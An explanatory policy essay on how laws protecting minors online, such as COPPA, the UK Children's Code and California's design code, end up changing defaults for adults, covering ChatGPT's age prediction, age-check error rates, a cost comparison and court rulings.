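# How youth protection law ends up setting default behaviour for adult users

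## How a rule about children can reach adults

In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out worldwide a statistical model that predicts from a ChatGPT account's behaviour whether its user is under 18. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adult subscribers who were moved to a version for teenagers, which blocked mature topics, and who resented having to send a selfie or an identity document to an outside firm, Persona, to get out. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new prediction can still move adults into ChatGPT for Teens even if they gave a date of birth at sign-up.

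Governments have regulated children's use of the internet since at least 1998, when the US Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The pace has picked up since 2020. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) mentions Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media, the British requirement that pornography sites check ages, and a Californian law that requires operating systems to send apps an age signal (the user's age bracket) by 2027. These measures are aimed at minors, but a service that complies with them also has to decide how to treat everyone else. Sometimes adults notice nothing, but when a measure meant for minors changes what adults get from a service, the change is a spillover.

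Spillovers matter most when they alter a default, meaning what a service or model does when the user has changed no setting and proved nothing about themselves. Whether they do depends largely on how the law treats a company's ignorance of its users' ages. Under an actual knowledge standard, duties towards minors begin only once the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company that does not ask can leave its defaults alone. An either-or duty instead requires the company to establish users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code has this form, as Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*.

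Age assurance covers all methods of establishing a user's age. The weakest is self-declaration, where the user types in a birth date or ticks a box. Age verification relies on an official document, or on a bank or government agency that has already seen one. Age estimation uses physical features, usually from a photograph of the face. Age inference, which includes ChatGPT's age prediction, uses behaviour such as the hours at which someone logs in. Lueks and colleagues also count parental controls as age assurance, because they let a parent vouch for a child's age on the child's device. Ma and colleagues reviewed 85 publications and found "age verification" used for document checks, facial estimates and self-reported birthdays alike, so an accuracy figure for "age verification" means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

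A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is an AI company's written description of how its models should behave. It can set the same defaults for all users or different defaults for different groups.

### Five routes to the adult user

A rule about children can reach adults when a company applies the protection to everybody. A company that sorts users by age may mistake some adults for minors, or it may sort them correctly but require adults to provide an identity document or a face scan first. It may also withhold a feature built for adults because minors might gain access to it. An AI company can train the protection into a single model that all its users share.

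Applying the protection to everybody is the simplest course, and either-or duties expressly allow it. It requires no age data and avoids misjudging anyone's age, but every adult loses whatever the protection removes. The alternatives all involve telling adults from minors, and how much adults lose under them depends on how well that can be done.

### Adults mistaken for minors

The most complete public figures on age-check errors are for face scans. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), from a trial funded by the Australian government, reports how facial systems from six vendors performed in a check meant to admit anyone aged 16 or over.

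| True age | Wrongly let through | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 59.37% | |
| 15 | 73.26% | |
| 16 | | 13.90% |
| 17 | | 8.66% |
| 18 | | 2.42% |
| 19 | | 6.29% |
| 20 | | 4.00% |
| 21 and over | | 1.44% |

Even a small error rate for adults affects many people. A service with a million users over 21 would turn away about 14,000 of them for seeming to be under an age limit at least five years below their age. The figures also make the field look slightly better than it is, because the testers left out two vendors whose systems did consistently badly. The dip at 18 has no obvious cause in how people age, which is a reason not to put much weight on small differences in the figures.

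The Australian Government called the technology effective in protecting young people when it announced the results. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group whose chair had resigned from the trial's advisory board, objected that the evidence contradicted some of the claims made for the technology. The critics have a point about a gate set at exactly 16, because nearly three in four 15-year-olds got through. The trial's answer is that services should not use such a gate without a buffer, a margin on either side of the legal age within which the service does not trust the estimate. A service for over-18s might accept people who look 21 or older, refuse those who look under 15, and ask everyone in between for better proof.

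A buffer keeps out more minors, but it also means that many young adults have to show a document. NIST, the US standards institute, expresses this trade-off through a "challenge age", the age a person must appear to have reached. Raising it reduces false positives, in which the system passes someone below the legal age, but increases false negatives, in which it refuses someone old enough. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported from NIST's results of May 2025 that the best system had a false positive rate of 1.7% with the challenge age at 25. A different vendor's system, among the best at not refusing eligible people, still refused 6% of the women and 12.8% of the men. The article gives no threshold for those refusals, so the two results cannot be compared directly. Still, a refusal rate of about one in eight eligible men suggests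 that even the better systems had considerable room for improvement at that point.

The errors also affect some groups more than others. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (2025) argues that people with poor cameras and lighting, in practice those with less money, will fail more often, and that bias in the training data will affect minorities most. The Australian trial found lower accuracy for some groups, including older adults and non-Caucasian users.

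There is less evidence on inferring age from behaviour, the method ChatGPT uses. Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on how well it works and rated the assurance it provides as low, or low to medium at best. They doubt that behaviour can reliably separate a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, and report expert opinion that such a guess is better used to trigger a proper check than to decide a user's age. User complaints are consistent with that assessment. PiunikaWeb (2025) collected posts from ChatGPT users, including paying subscribers, who met unexpected requests for identification, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) noted that YouTube's age prediction had also flagged many adults' accounts. Such complaints show that adults are misclassified but not how often, since adults whom the system classed correctly had nothing to complain about.

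### The price of proving one's age

An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can usually correct the error, but only by giving up some privacy. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reported that OpenAI called the occasional ID check "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered it worthwhile. When OpenAI announced its plans for age prediction, it ranked teenagers' safety above privacy and freedom where the three conflict.

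How much privacy adults lose depends on who sees the evidence of their age and how long they keep it. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, according to OpenAI, which receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. In an interim finding quoted by Biometric Update, the Australian trial reported that some other vendors were building tools that would let police, regulators or coroners retrace a person's age checks. It warned that such tools could lead vendors to collect and keep more data than necessary, raising the risk of privacy breaches. Someone who browses without an account has to prove their age again on each visit, so Lueks and colleagues expect both sites and users to drift towards permanent accounts, which bring tracking with them.

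Some adults don't have the ID that an age check requires. Lueks and colleagues cite a figure that about 11% of adults in the United States lack a driving licence or similar photo ID. Homeless people, migrants and foreign visitors are more likely than others to lack whatever document a given system accepts. A face scan doesn't require a document, but it is prone to the errors in the table above.

Some adults could prove their age but would rather not. Surveys gathered by Lueks and colleagues show that far more adults support age checks than are willing to undergo one. In Britain, 78% of adults agreed in 2023 that pornography sites should check ages. In a later British poll, only 37% were willing to prove their own age for social media, and 19% for a dating app. An Australian study found two-thirds of adults comfortable showing an official ID, 38% comfortable with a face scan or voice print,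 and 16% comfortable with technology that tracks their activity to guess their age. Lueks and colleagues call acceptance of document checks "high", which describes support for the principle better than willingness to comply. Activity tracking, the least popular method, suits chatbots best because it requires no action from the user and runs on data the company already holds.

Adults who decline an age check matter as much to this spillover as adults whom the check misclassifies. They are left with the teenage version, but they aren't included in measures of the check's accuracy. Research has mostly overlooked what recourse wrongly classified users should have. Ma and colleagues found that the literature discusses rights and privacy at length but seldom connects a failure to the institution responsible for it or to a remedy for the person shut out.

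### Withheld features and shared models

Minors can get past even an accurate age check by borrowing a parent's login or using an account that an adult set up for them. Lueks and colleagues conclude that no method prevents this, although continuous inference may detect that the user has changed. A company that expects blame for each minor who gets through therefore has a reason to postpone or drop features that are lawful for adults. When age prediction went live in ChatGPT, TechRadar reported that OpenAI planned to follow it with an "adult mode". This sequence suggests that adults had to wait for the feature until OpenAI had a way to keep children out.

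Training a protection into a shared model is peculiar to AI. A language model's behaviour depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a company trains the model to refuse romantic role-play in all circumstances, the refusal is built into the weights and applies to every user of that model, whether they are 14 or 40.

The company can instead make the behaviour depend on the account. One way is through the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the service places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. If the service states in one account's prompt that the user is a teenager, the model receives different text for that account even when another user types the same question, and a model trained to follow such instructions will answer the two users differently. The company can also use a filter, a separate program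 that checks the user's message or the model's draft reply and blocks certain material, with stricter settings for some accounts. Other options are to write a separate policy for minors and train the model to follow it for accounts in that category, or to send those accounts to a different model.

ChatGPT already behaves differently for accounts it classes as under 18. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that the policy for these users rules out romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. OpenAI has also published separate principles for how its models should treat under-18s, and according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), sorting accounts by age allows the company to "treat adults like adults". OpenAI therefore has alternatives to training a child protection into every user's model. However, prompts and filters work only where the company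 controls the service. A developer who downloads a model's weights can discard both, so a protection that the company wants to survive the download has to be in the weights. Many outside developers also pass on no information about age, which leaves the model specification to determine how the model treats users of unknown age.

### When separate versions pay

Whether a company separates adults from minors depends partly on cost. The following comparison uses invented numbers to illustrate the decision.

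Suppose a service has A adult users, each of whom loses value v if they get the version for children. One version for all then costs

A × v

Two versions cost

C + A × (f × v + k) + M × m × L

Here C is the fixed cost of building and running the second version, f is the share of adults the system misjudges, and k is the cost of the age checks per adult. M is the number of minors, m is the share of them the system misses, and L is the expected liability for each minor missed.

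In this example, a service has 100,000 minors and 1,000,000 adults, who would each lose $2 if treated as minors. Building separate versions for the two groups costs $500,000. Age checks cost $0.30 per adult, or $300,000, and misjudge 5% of adults, who lose a total of $100,000. The checks also miss 12% of minors, which creates a liability of $50 for each one missed, or $600,000. The table gives the total cost and two variations, the second for a service with a tenth as many users.

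| Case | One version for all | Two versions | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 adults, L = $50 | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 | Two versions |
| 1,000,000 adults, L = $100 | $2,000,000 | $2,100,000 | One version |
| 100,000 adults, L = $50 | $200,000 | $600,000 | One version |

With these figures, the large company separates its users until the liability per missed minor, L, reaches about $92. Above that, it treats everyone as a child. A liability that high is more plausible than it may look, because L is an average over many harmless cases and a few terrible ones. One $1 million claim for every 10,000 missed minors makes it $100. OpenAI was facing a string of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people when it launched its teenage version, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). The small company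 stays with one version because it has too few adults over whom to spread the fixed cost. If L is $50, separating users is worthwhile only above 500,000 adults.

Liability also affects how a company that does separate its users by age will tune its system. In the first case, halving the share of missed minors from 12% to 6% would save $300,000. If each misjudged adult costs $2, the share of adults misjudged could rise from 5% to 20% before that saving was gone. TechRadar reports that ChatGPT's system errs on the side of caution when it is unsure, as one would expect if the company were making this calculation.

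The comparison favours adults by assuming that the company bears their whole loss, but an annoyed subscriber may keep paying. If the company bears only half of the $2 loss, one version costs it $1 million and two cost $1.45 million. It then gives everyone the children's version, although adults and the company together would be better off with two.

The table favours the single version by assuming that the children's version leaves no liability. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, found that some of the guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens worked and others failed. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent, and the parent got no alert. If protections fail for, say, one minor in ten, the single version also carries liability and loses part of its advantage. At $100 per case, it would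 cost $3 million against $2.98 million for two versions, just enough to reverse the second row of the table. Fowler proposes restricting ChatGPT to adults until OpenAI fixes the faults. That would free adults from teenage defaults, but enforcing it would require age checks for all of them.

The fixed cost is the easiest term for governments to change. If phones pass an age signal to every app, a small company no longer has to build its own system. If that cut its fixed cost from $500,000 to $50,000, two versions would cost the service in the last row $150,000, less than the $200,000 for one. Lueks and colleagues favour device-based checks partly because they are easy for services to adopt, but warn that they give Apple and Google even more market power.

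## YouTube after 2019 and the UK Children's Code

Since January 2020, YouTube has disabled comments, notifications and personalised advertising on videos labelled "made for kids" for all viewers, including adults. It applies these restrictions according to the video, whereas a company that wants to treat adults and children differently usually has to sort its users by age.

This arrangement goes back to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a service to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the law, says in its amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) that this duty applies to operators whose service is directed to children and to those who actually know that they are collecting a child's data. In an earlier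 proposal to amend the rule, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2024), the FTC wrote that operators of services directed to children "must presume that all users are children", so the age of the individual visitor makes no difference.

YouTube presented itself as a site for a general audience, so it might have expected to have no obligations until it learned that a particular viewer was under 13. The FTC weakened that position with two amendments in 2013. It extended "personal information" to persistent identifiers, such as the number in a cookie that lets an advertiser recognise the same browser again. It also extended liability to companies that know they are collecting data from the users of someone else's child-directed service, which can include a toy maker's YouTube channel. YouTube could therefore be liable if it knew that a channel was for children, even if it knew nothing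 about the viewer.

In September 2019 the FTC and the New York Attorney General alleged that YouTube knew children were watching. It had told Mattel, the maker of Barbie, that it led the top television channels in reaching children aged 6 to 11, but had told an advertising company that it had no users under 13. Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, of which $136 million went to the FTC and $34 million to New York. They also agreed to build a system for channel owners to mark child-directed videos, to warn those owners that COPPA might apply to them, and to obtain parental consent before collecting children's data.

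The settlement terms the FTC announced did not mention comments, playlists or adult viewers, and YouTube itself decided how to handle these. On the day of the settlement, it announced that it would treat data from anyone watching children's content as a child's data, whatever the user's age, and it began applying the policy worldwide in January 2020. Adults cannot restore any of the more than a dozen functions that its help page *Watching "made for kids" content* lists as missing, including live chat, channel memberships, the donate button and saving a video to watch later.

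The settlement plainly caused the change but does not fully explain it. COPPA lets a service use identifiers for its "internal operations", which include personalising content. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a study of the settlement's effects, therefore suggests that YouTube may have removed more than the law required. YouTube had also closed the comments on many children's videos earlier in 2019 to keep out predatory commenters, and no American rule required it to change the page for viewers in Brazil or Poland.

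### Why adults got no exemption

The FTC had considered an exemption for adults before it settled the case. In July 2019, in its *Request for Public Comment on the Federal Trade Commission's Implementation* (2019), it asked whether COPPA should let general platforms rebut the presumption that everyone watching a children's video is a child. YouTube wanted this, and ThePrint's *Don't assume only kids are watching kids videos, YouTube says* quoted its argument that adults watch favourite cartoons from their childhood and teachers look for material to show their students. Google proposed asking users their age without hinting at the right answer, then confirming who was present with a password, fingerprint or device PIN.

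Opponents replied that families share devices. A coalition of 19 consumer groups warned that large numbers of children would pass for adults by watching on a parent's account. SuperAwesome, a company that provides technology for children's services, argued that when an adult's account is logged in on a children's video, the viewer is nearly always a child using the adult's phone, and that the few real adults' interest in personalised advertising did not justify tracking the children. A better age check would not solve this problem, because a child can still watch on a parent's login.

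In January 2024, the FTC sided with the opponents of an exemption. It accepted that one would give adults "additional functionality and convenience", but held that this did not outweigh children's privacy. Adults therefore lost these functions because of the regulator's deliberate choice as well as YouTube's caution. The FTC's summary of both sides' arguments included no figure for how many adults watch children's videos.

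The FTC has since become more interested in checking ages. In September 2025 it settled with Disney, which it accused of failing to label some YouTube videos as made for kids. Disney agreed to pay $10 million and to review every video it uploads for ten years. Ferguson (2025) explained in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that Disney may phase out the review if YouTube adopts age assurance that ensures compliance with COPPA. The FTC later described the condition as technology that can determine the age, or age range, of all YouTube users. According to Mondaq's *FTC announces COPPA policy enforcement statement, forthcoming rule review*, the agency's leaders strongly support age verification and plan another review of the COPPA Rule. If YouTube adopted such technology, adults might recover their comments and playlists, but every viewer would first have to go through some form of age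 check.

### What happened to children's videos

Adults who watched children's videos lost functions on the page. They may also have had fewer or worse videos to choose from, because videos without personalised advertising earn less. YouTube does not publish its advertising prices, but one creator who shared data with Johnson and colleagues saw prices fall by 73%.

Johnson and colleagues followed 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Before the settlement, 697 of these channels had released only children's videos, 597 a mixture, and 3,772 no children's videos. The last group served as the comparison because the settlement's restrictions did not apply to videos outside the children's category. The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison channels from the change in the children's channels over the same weeks.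 This removes the effect of anything that affected all channels alike, such as the lull after Christmas.

For views, the equation was in essence

log(views + 1) = b₁ × (children's channel, after 1 January 2020) + b₂ × (mixed channel, after 1 January 2020) + channel effect + week effect + error

The channel effect accounts for lasting differences between channels, and the week effect accounts for anything that affected all channels in a given week. The estimate of b₁ was −0.222 on a logarithmic scale, or a fall of about 20%.

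| Change relative to the comparison channels | Children's channels | Mixed channels |
|---|---|---|
| Videos released | −18% | −16% |
| Views | −20% | −13% |
| New subscriptions | −25% | −24% |

Small children's channels lost the most views. The quarter with the fewest subscribers lost about 36%, while the largest quarter saw no significant change. Quality also declined: the final version of *COPPAcalypse?*, published in *Management Science*, reports that the share of original content fell by 9% and manual captioning by 28%, close to the working paper's 11% and 27%.

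A comparison group makes this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but it still has weaknesses. The pandemic began ten weeks after the restrictions did, and it may have changed children's viewing more than other people's. Advertisers who left children's videos may have moved their money to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate the gap. The data on views begin only in October 2019, after YouTube had announced the policy. Johnson and colleagues also cannot separate the effects of losing personalised advertising and personalised recommendations, because both ended on the same day.

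The study provides little evidence about adults. Johnson and colleagues counted views by channel, not by the viewer's age, so the 20% fall in views could be entirely among children, or adults could have left faster than children did. View counts also don't measure the loss of functions. A teacher who watches a science clip but can no longer save it to a playlist still adds one view. Mixed channels shifted towards videos for older viewers, cutting the share of children's videos in their output by 36%, but they also released fewer videos overall, so adults may not have had more to watch. The study does establish that a rule about children's data reduced the supply of free children's videos for everyone who wanted them, including any adults.

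### The choice in Standard 3

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, bases companies' duties on who uses their services. It sets 15 standards on personal data for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. It came into force in September 2020, and companies had until 2 September 2021 to comply. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, wrote and enforces the code.

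Standard 3, set out in the ICO's *Age appropriate application*, requires a service either to establish age with a certainty "appropriate to the risks" that its use of data creates for children, or to "apply the standards in this code to all your users instead". A typed birth date may be enough for a service that does little with personal data, but not for one that profiles its users and shares the results with other companies.

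According to the ICO, a company first assesses the risks its use of data poses to children, then considers how sure it is of each user's age, and then judges whether that certainty matches the risk. If it does, the company may apply the protections only to children. If it doesn't, the company can find out more about users' ages, give everyone the protections, or reduce the risk until what it already knows about their ages is good enough. The short form of the standard suggests only two options.

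Suppose a photo-sharing app puts each picture on a public map and has only the birth dates users typed in as evidence of their ages. Under the code, the company could add a face scan or another age check and hide only children's locations. It could also turn location sharing off by default for all users and let adults turn it back on. A third permitted option is to reduce the risk by deleting the map, which would remove it for adults as well.

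The ICO anticipated the complaint that the universal option would treat adults like children. It wrote that applying the standards to everybody does not mean "that adult users have to be infantilised", only that all users get some basic protection for their data by default. A company may still use what it knows about a user's age, for instance by showing a self-declared adult the adult version of its privacy notice and offering the simpler versions alongside. The code covers data, while a separate British law, the Online Safety Act, governs children's access to pornography and other harmful content. An adult on a service that chose the universal option would therefore notice a private profile or a location setting turned off by default. They could usually change either, but they cannot turn off YouTube's restrictions on children's videos.

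The code does not prescribe a method of checking age, and the ICO advises against making a passport or similar document the only option unless the risk warrants it, partly because of the effect on adults' privacy. But the ICO has become less tolerant of weak methods. In its *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025), it called self-declaration on its own inappropriate for high-risk services and named 17 platforms for closer monitoring. It had also asked six organisations how they infer age from behaviour, as ChatGPT's age prediction does. Only two used such profiling to remove children under 13, and both had people review the flagged accounts. The ICO concluded that profiling cannot replace a robust age gate where the law requires one. It has also begun to impose fines, including on Reddit and the image-sharing site Imgur. As weak checks become less acceptable, a company has to spend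 more to keep separate defaults for adults, and giving everyone the same defaults becomes relatively cheaper.

### Who got the changes, and where

Few large companies seem to have taken the universal option. *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, written by Mootz and Blocker for Children and Screens, an institute that studies digital media and child development, has the fullest list of what companies did instead. It covers YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon's marketplace and Google Search. The table sorts some of the assessment's examples, along with two cases reported by the ICO and YouTube's policy on children's videos, by who received the change and where it applied.

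| Change | Who | Where |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: accounts private by default | Under-16s | Britain and the US |
| TikTok: no notifications after 9 pm (ages 13–15) or 10 pm (16–17) | Minors | Britain and the US |
| TikTok: personalised adverts only for those who opt in | Under-18s | At least Britain |
| Instagram: accounts private by default | Under-16s | At least Britain |
| YouTube: uploads private by default | Under-18s | At least Britain |
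| Google: SafeSearch, which filters explicit results, on by default | Under-18s | At least Britain |
| Google: more kinds of personal information removable from search | Everyone | At least Britain |
| TikTok: new ways to reset the recommendation feed | Everyone | At least Britain |
| Flickr: adults-only terms of service | Minors excluded | At least Britain |
| Frog: withdrawal from the market | Everyone | Britain only |
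| YouTube: functions removed from children's videos (under COPPA) | Everyone | Worldwide |

The large platforms apply the new defaults only to users under 16 or 18, and left adults' settings as they were. Most of the changes that reached everyone are tools that users have to find and switch on, such as TikTok's keyword filters or Instagram's option to hide a particular person's comments. This fits the cost comparison for a service with many users, because a company that earns its money from personalised advertising to adults has good reason to build a second version for teenagers.

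Treating minors and adults separately still affected adults in limited ways. Instagram began asking for a date of birth at sign-up and stopped adults from messaging much younger users. YouTube used machine learning to find under-age viewers and required a "hard identifier", such as a credit card, from anyone it flagged, which would include some adults.

Where the changes applied is harder to establish. Mootz and Blocker left out changes that did not apply in Britain, but did not record where else each one applied. They cite TikTok's US newsroom for its private accounts and notification curfew, so both applied outside Britain too. *Five years of the Children's Code* (2026), by the 5Rights Foundation, also reports that major companies later announced similar protections in the United States. 5Rights, a British charity that campaigns for children's rights online, treats this as a success for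 the code. It may be one, but the US announcements may also have had American causes, and "similar" protections could differ in their age limits and exceptions.

Some smaller services instead excluded children or withdrew from Britain. In its 2025 update, the ICO reported that Flickr and a social app called BeFriend had restricted themselves to adults after questions about their treatment of children's data. This spares adults a children's version but shuts teenagers out. Frog, another social app, left Britain, so its British adult users lost the service too. Imgur had become unavailable in Britain by December 2025, while the ICO was investigating it. A company's withdrawal is the largest spillover for adults in Britain, but the lists of improved defaults don't include it.

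### How well the counts establish cause

Mootz and Blocker counted 91 changes across six platforms and said the code "catalyzed" them. Five researchers read the platforms' press releases from May 2018 to September 2023 and noted each change that affected minors and brought the platform closer to the code's standards. One of them then reviewed the list for consistency. The researchers logged the parts of a single announcement separately where they could. The four categories contain 44, 43, 31 and 11 changes, a total of 129, so many of the 91 changes are in more than one category.

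This procedure counts changes that are consistent with the code, whatever caused them. The period starts more than two years before the code came into force and includes features that a company might have introduced anyway, such as Instagram's filter for bullying comments. Mootz and Blocker acknowledge that some changes may have been responses to California's copy of the code. American enforcement may also have caused some, since YouTube was changing how it treated children in the same years to comply with the FTC settlement. The count also gives every change the same weight, so a clearer reporting menu adds as much to the total as making every 14-year-old's account private.

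5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) gives a higher figure of 128 changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024. Wood, a former regulator, worked from company announcements and 8 replies to an information request he sent to 50 businesses. The total includes steps that companies took in anticipation of a law as well as after it, and it also covers two other laws, the Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. The London School of Economics nevertheless described the changes as the result of legislation when it publicised the report in *Social media companies make significant child privacy and safety changes* (2024).

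The best evidence for that description is timing. Of the 128 changes, Wood logged 42 in 2021, the year of the code's deadline, and fewer in every other year. The companies had also publicly endorsed the code, according to Mootz and Blocker. This peak is hard to explain if the code had no influence, but it doesn't show how many of the 42 changes would have happened anyway, or which of the code's standards prompted the rest.

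Researchers could in principle test the effect of the Children's Code as Johnson and colleagues tested the YouTube settlement, by comparing British accounts with accounts in countries without such a code. But this becomes harder as companies apply the same changes in more countries. If a company gives teenagers everywhere the new default on the same day, the comparison will find no difference between British and foreign accounts, even if the British code was the only reason for the change.

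The ICO's record is more persuasive for smaller platforms. The regulator assessed 32 services, raised questions with 12 about their default privacy settings, and reported that Dailymotion, Hoop, Twitch and Viber then made the changes it had asked for. The ICO is describing its own success, but its account links specific requests to specific changes. It estimates that improvements since April 2024 have affected more than three million child users, but its update includes no equivalent figure for adults.

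A second count, 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), found 108 changes between 2024 and 2026 across 70 platforms, including AI chatbots and games. Only five platforms answered its questions, and several large ones said they lacked the resources. The two totals don't show whether change sped up or slowed down, because the later study covered far more services over a shorter period. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* contrasts the default protections common in the first study with a later move by large platforms towards controls that parents must operate. Parental controls don't change adults' defaults, so this trend makes spillover less likely. It may also protect fewer children, since many parents never open the settings. Internet Policy Review's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* adds that visible changes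 by platforms don't prove that children are safer.

### Whether adults gain from children's defaults

Spillover may benefit adults. 5Rights argues that companies build profiles from what children watch and search for, use them to hold children's attention, and should collect less data in the first place. It cites ICO research in which 76% of children said that seeing more of the same kind of content kept them online longer than they wanted. The same reasoning may apply to adults. They scroll through the same kinds of feed, and many never change a setting, so a private default would protect them too. Johnson and colleagues mention economic research suggesting that adults have trouble controlling how much YouTube they watch, although another study they cite found no sign of addiction to it.

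Adults can already choose stricter settings, and many like personalisation. Google told the FTC that treating every viewer of children's videos as a child forced it to make the experience worse for adults. Individual users also don't see how turning off personalised advertising reduces the money that pays for free content. When YouTube removed personalised advertising and recommendations, the affected creators produced 18% less. If a service turned personalised advertising off by default for all adults, and most left it off, its creators could lose income similarly.

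The argument that adults gain is strongest where they can reverse the default with one tap. An adult who wants a public profile can still have one, while those who never thought about the setting are better protected. The argument is much weaker for functions that a company removes outright, because adults who valued them cannot turn them back on. Most of the code's standards on settings let adults reverse the default, but YouTube's treatment of children's videos does not. Even a reversible default can reduce the income that pays for free content. Neither Johnson and colleagues nor the published counts measured what adults gained or lost overall.

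### The code after the 2025 Act

The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that the code creates no new obligations but is the ICO's main means of judging whether a service has complied with the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law. A company that ignores Standard 3 therefore risks being found in breach of the UK GDPR.

The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, wrote part of the code's approach into the GDPR. 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law* describes an amendment to Article 25, on data protection by design, that requires services to take account of the higher standard of protection children are entitled to. The duty took effect on 5 February 2026. According to CMS's *UK data protection*, services that children are likely to use must now consider how best to protect and support them, and take into account that children are less aware of the risks and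 have different needs at different ages. The choice between checking ages and protecting everyone remains in the code, but is not part of the new duty as CMS summarises it.

5Rights welcomed the amendment but warned that other parts of the Act could weaken the code's foundations. The Act lets companies reuse data for more purposes and relaxes some rules on automated decisions. The ICO has marked its introductory guidance, *The Children's Code*, as under review. On 15 May 2026 it also updated *Children and the UK GDPR*, which directs services to the relevant standards of the code. Mondaq reported that this update did not amend the code, that revisions should follow later, and that any new version must go before Parliament. In September 2026 5Rights called on the government to put the code into primary legislation, arguing that weak enforcement had kept it from having its intended effect. Standard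 3 applies unchanged until a revised code replaces the current one.

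## California's design code and the constitutional limit on restricting adults

In 2022 California wrote the British choice between checking ages and protecting everyone into a statute. Its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act requires a business either to estimate the ages of its young users, with a certainty that matches the risks of its data practices, or to "apply the privacy and data protections afforded to children to all consumers". The legislature passed it unanimously. Judge Milan Smith (2026) writes in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* that a committee report contrasted the Act with earlier laws that let platforms treat every user as an adult until they actually knew otherwise.

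The Act covers businesses that exceed certain revenue or data thresholds and offer online services that people under 18 are likely to use. It lists six indicators of such a service, including company research showing that many users are children, and cartoons, games or advertisements aimed at children. A covered business had to assess in writing the risks its service posed to children, set privacy controls to a high level by default, and avoid profiling children by default unless it met certain conditions. The Act also banned some uses of "dark patterns", interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose.

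Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. In the earlier cost comparison, the large company stopped separating adults from minors once its expected liability passed about $92 per missed minor. A 4% chance of the full negligence penalty is an expected liability of $100, which is above that threshold. A company that doubted whether its age estimates would satisfy the state would therefore have a reason to give everyone the children's settings. *Age Appropriate Design Codes* (2022), a law firm's comment on the bill, raised the opposite possibility, that companies would identify and age-check every user of every online service.

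NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued in December 2022, before the Act took effect. It argued mainly that the Act violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

### What is fit for children

The challengers' main argument is much older than the internet. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges a Nebraska social media law, lists earlier supposed dangers to minors, including books, films, rock music and video games. The Supreme Court has decided leading cases on books, the early internet and video games.

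*Butler v. Michigan* (1957) concerned a state law that made it a crime to offer the general public a book tending to corrupt the young. Alfred Butler sold a novel to a police officer in Detroit, and a court fined him $100. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the law would reduce Michigan's adults to reading only what is fit for children, and compared it to burning the house to roast the pig. Michigan already had a separate law against selling such books to minors, so it could protect them without restricting sales to adults.

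*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) dealt with the difficulty that a website, unlike a bookseller, usually can't see its customers. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send "indecent" material to someone under 18 or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Speakers had a defense if they restricted access, for instance by requiring a credit card or an adult access code. This gave them a choice much like the one in California's code, except that the penalty was prison and the rule applied to what they said.

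The Supreme Court held that the Act suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to exchange. The Court accepted findings that nobody could reliably verify users' ages in chat rooms or newsgroups, and that checks would cost many non-commercial websites too much. The defence was therefore useless to many speakers, who could comply only by keeping everything suitable for children. Part of this reasoning depended on the technology of the time, so states could later argue that it no longer applied.

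*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) concerned a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. Adults could still buy the games, so *Butler* did not settle the case. The Court ruled that video games are protected speech and that minors have free speech rights. States may keep some sexual material from minors, but they have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

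The Court therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts generally use this test for laws that single out speech for its subject or message. California failed the test because its studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and small effects on aggression, and because the law ignored violence in other media. *Brown* makes it harder for a state to limit a content rule to minors, and under *Butler* the state cannot avoid that difficulty by applying the rule to everyone.

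### Three rulings on the Act

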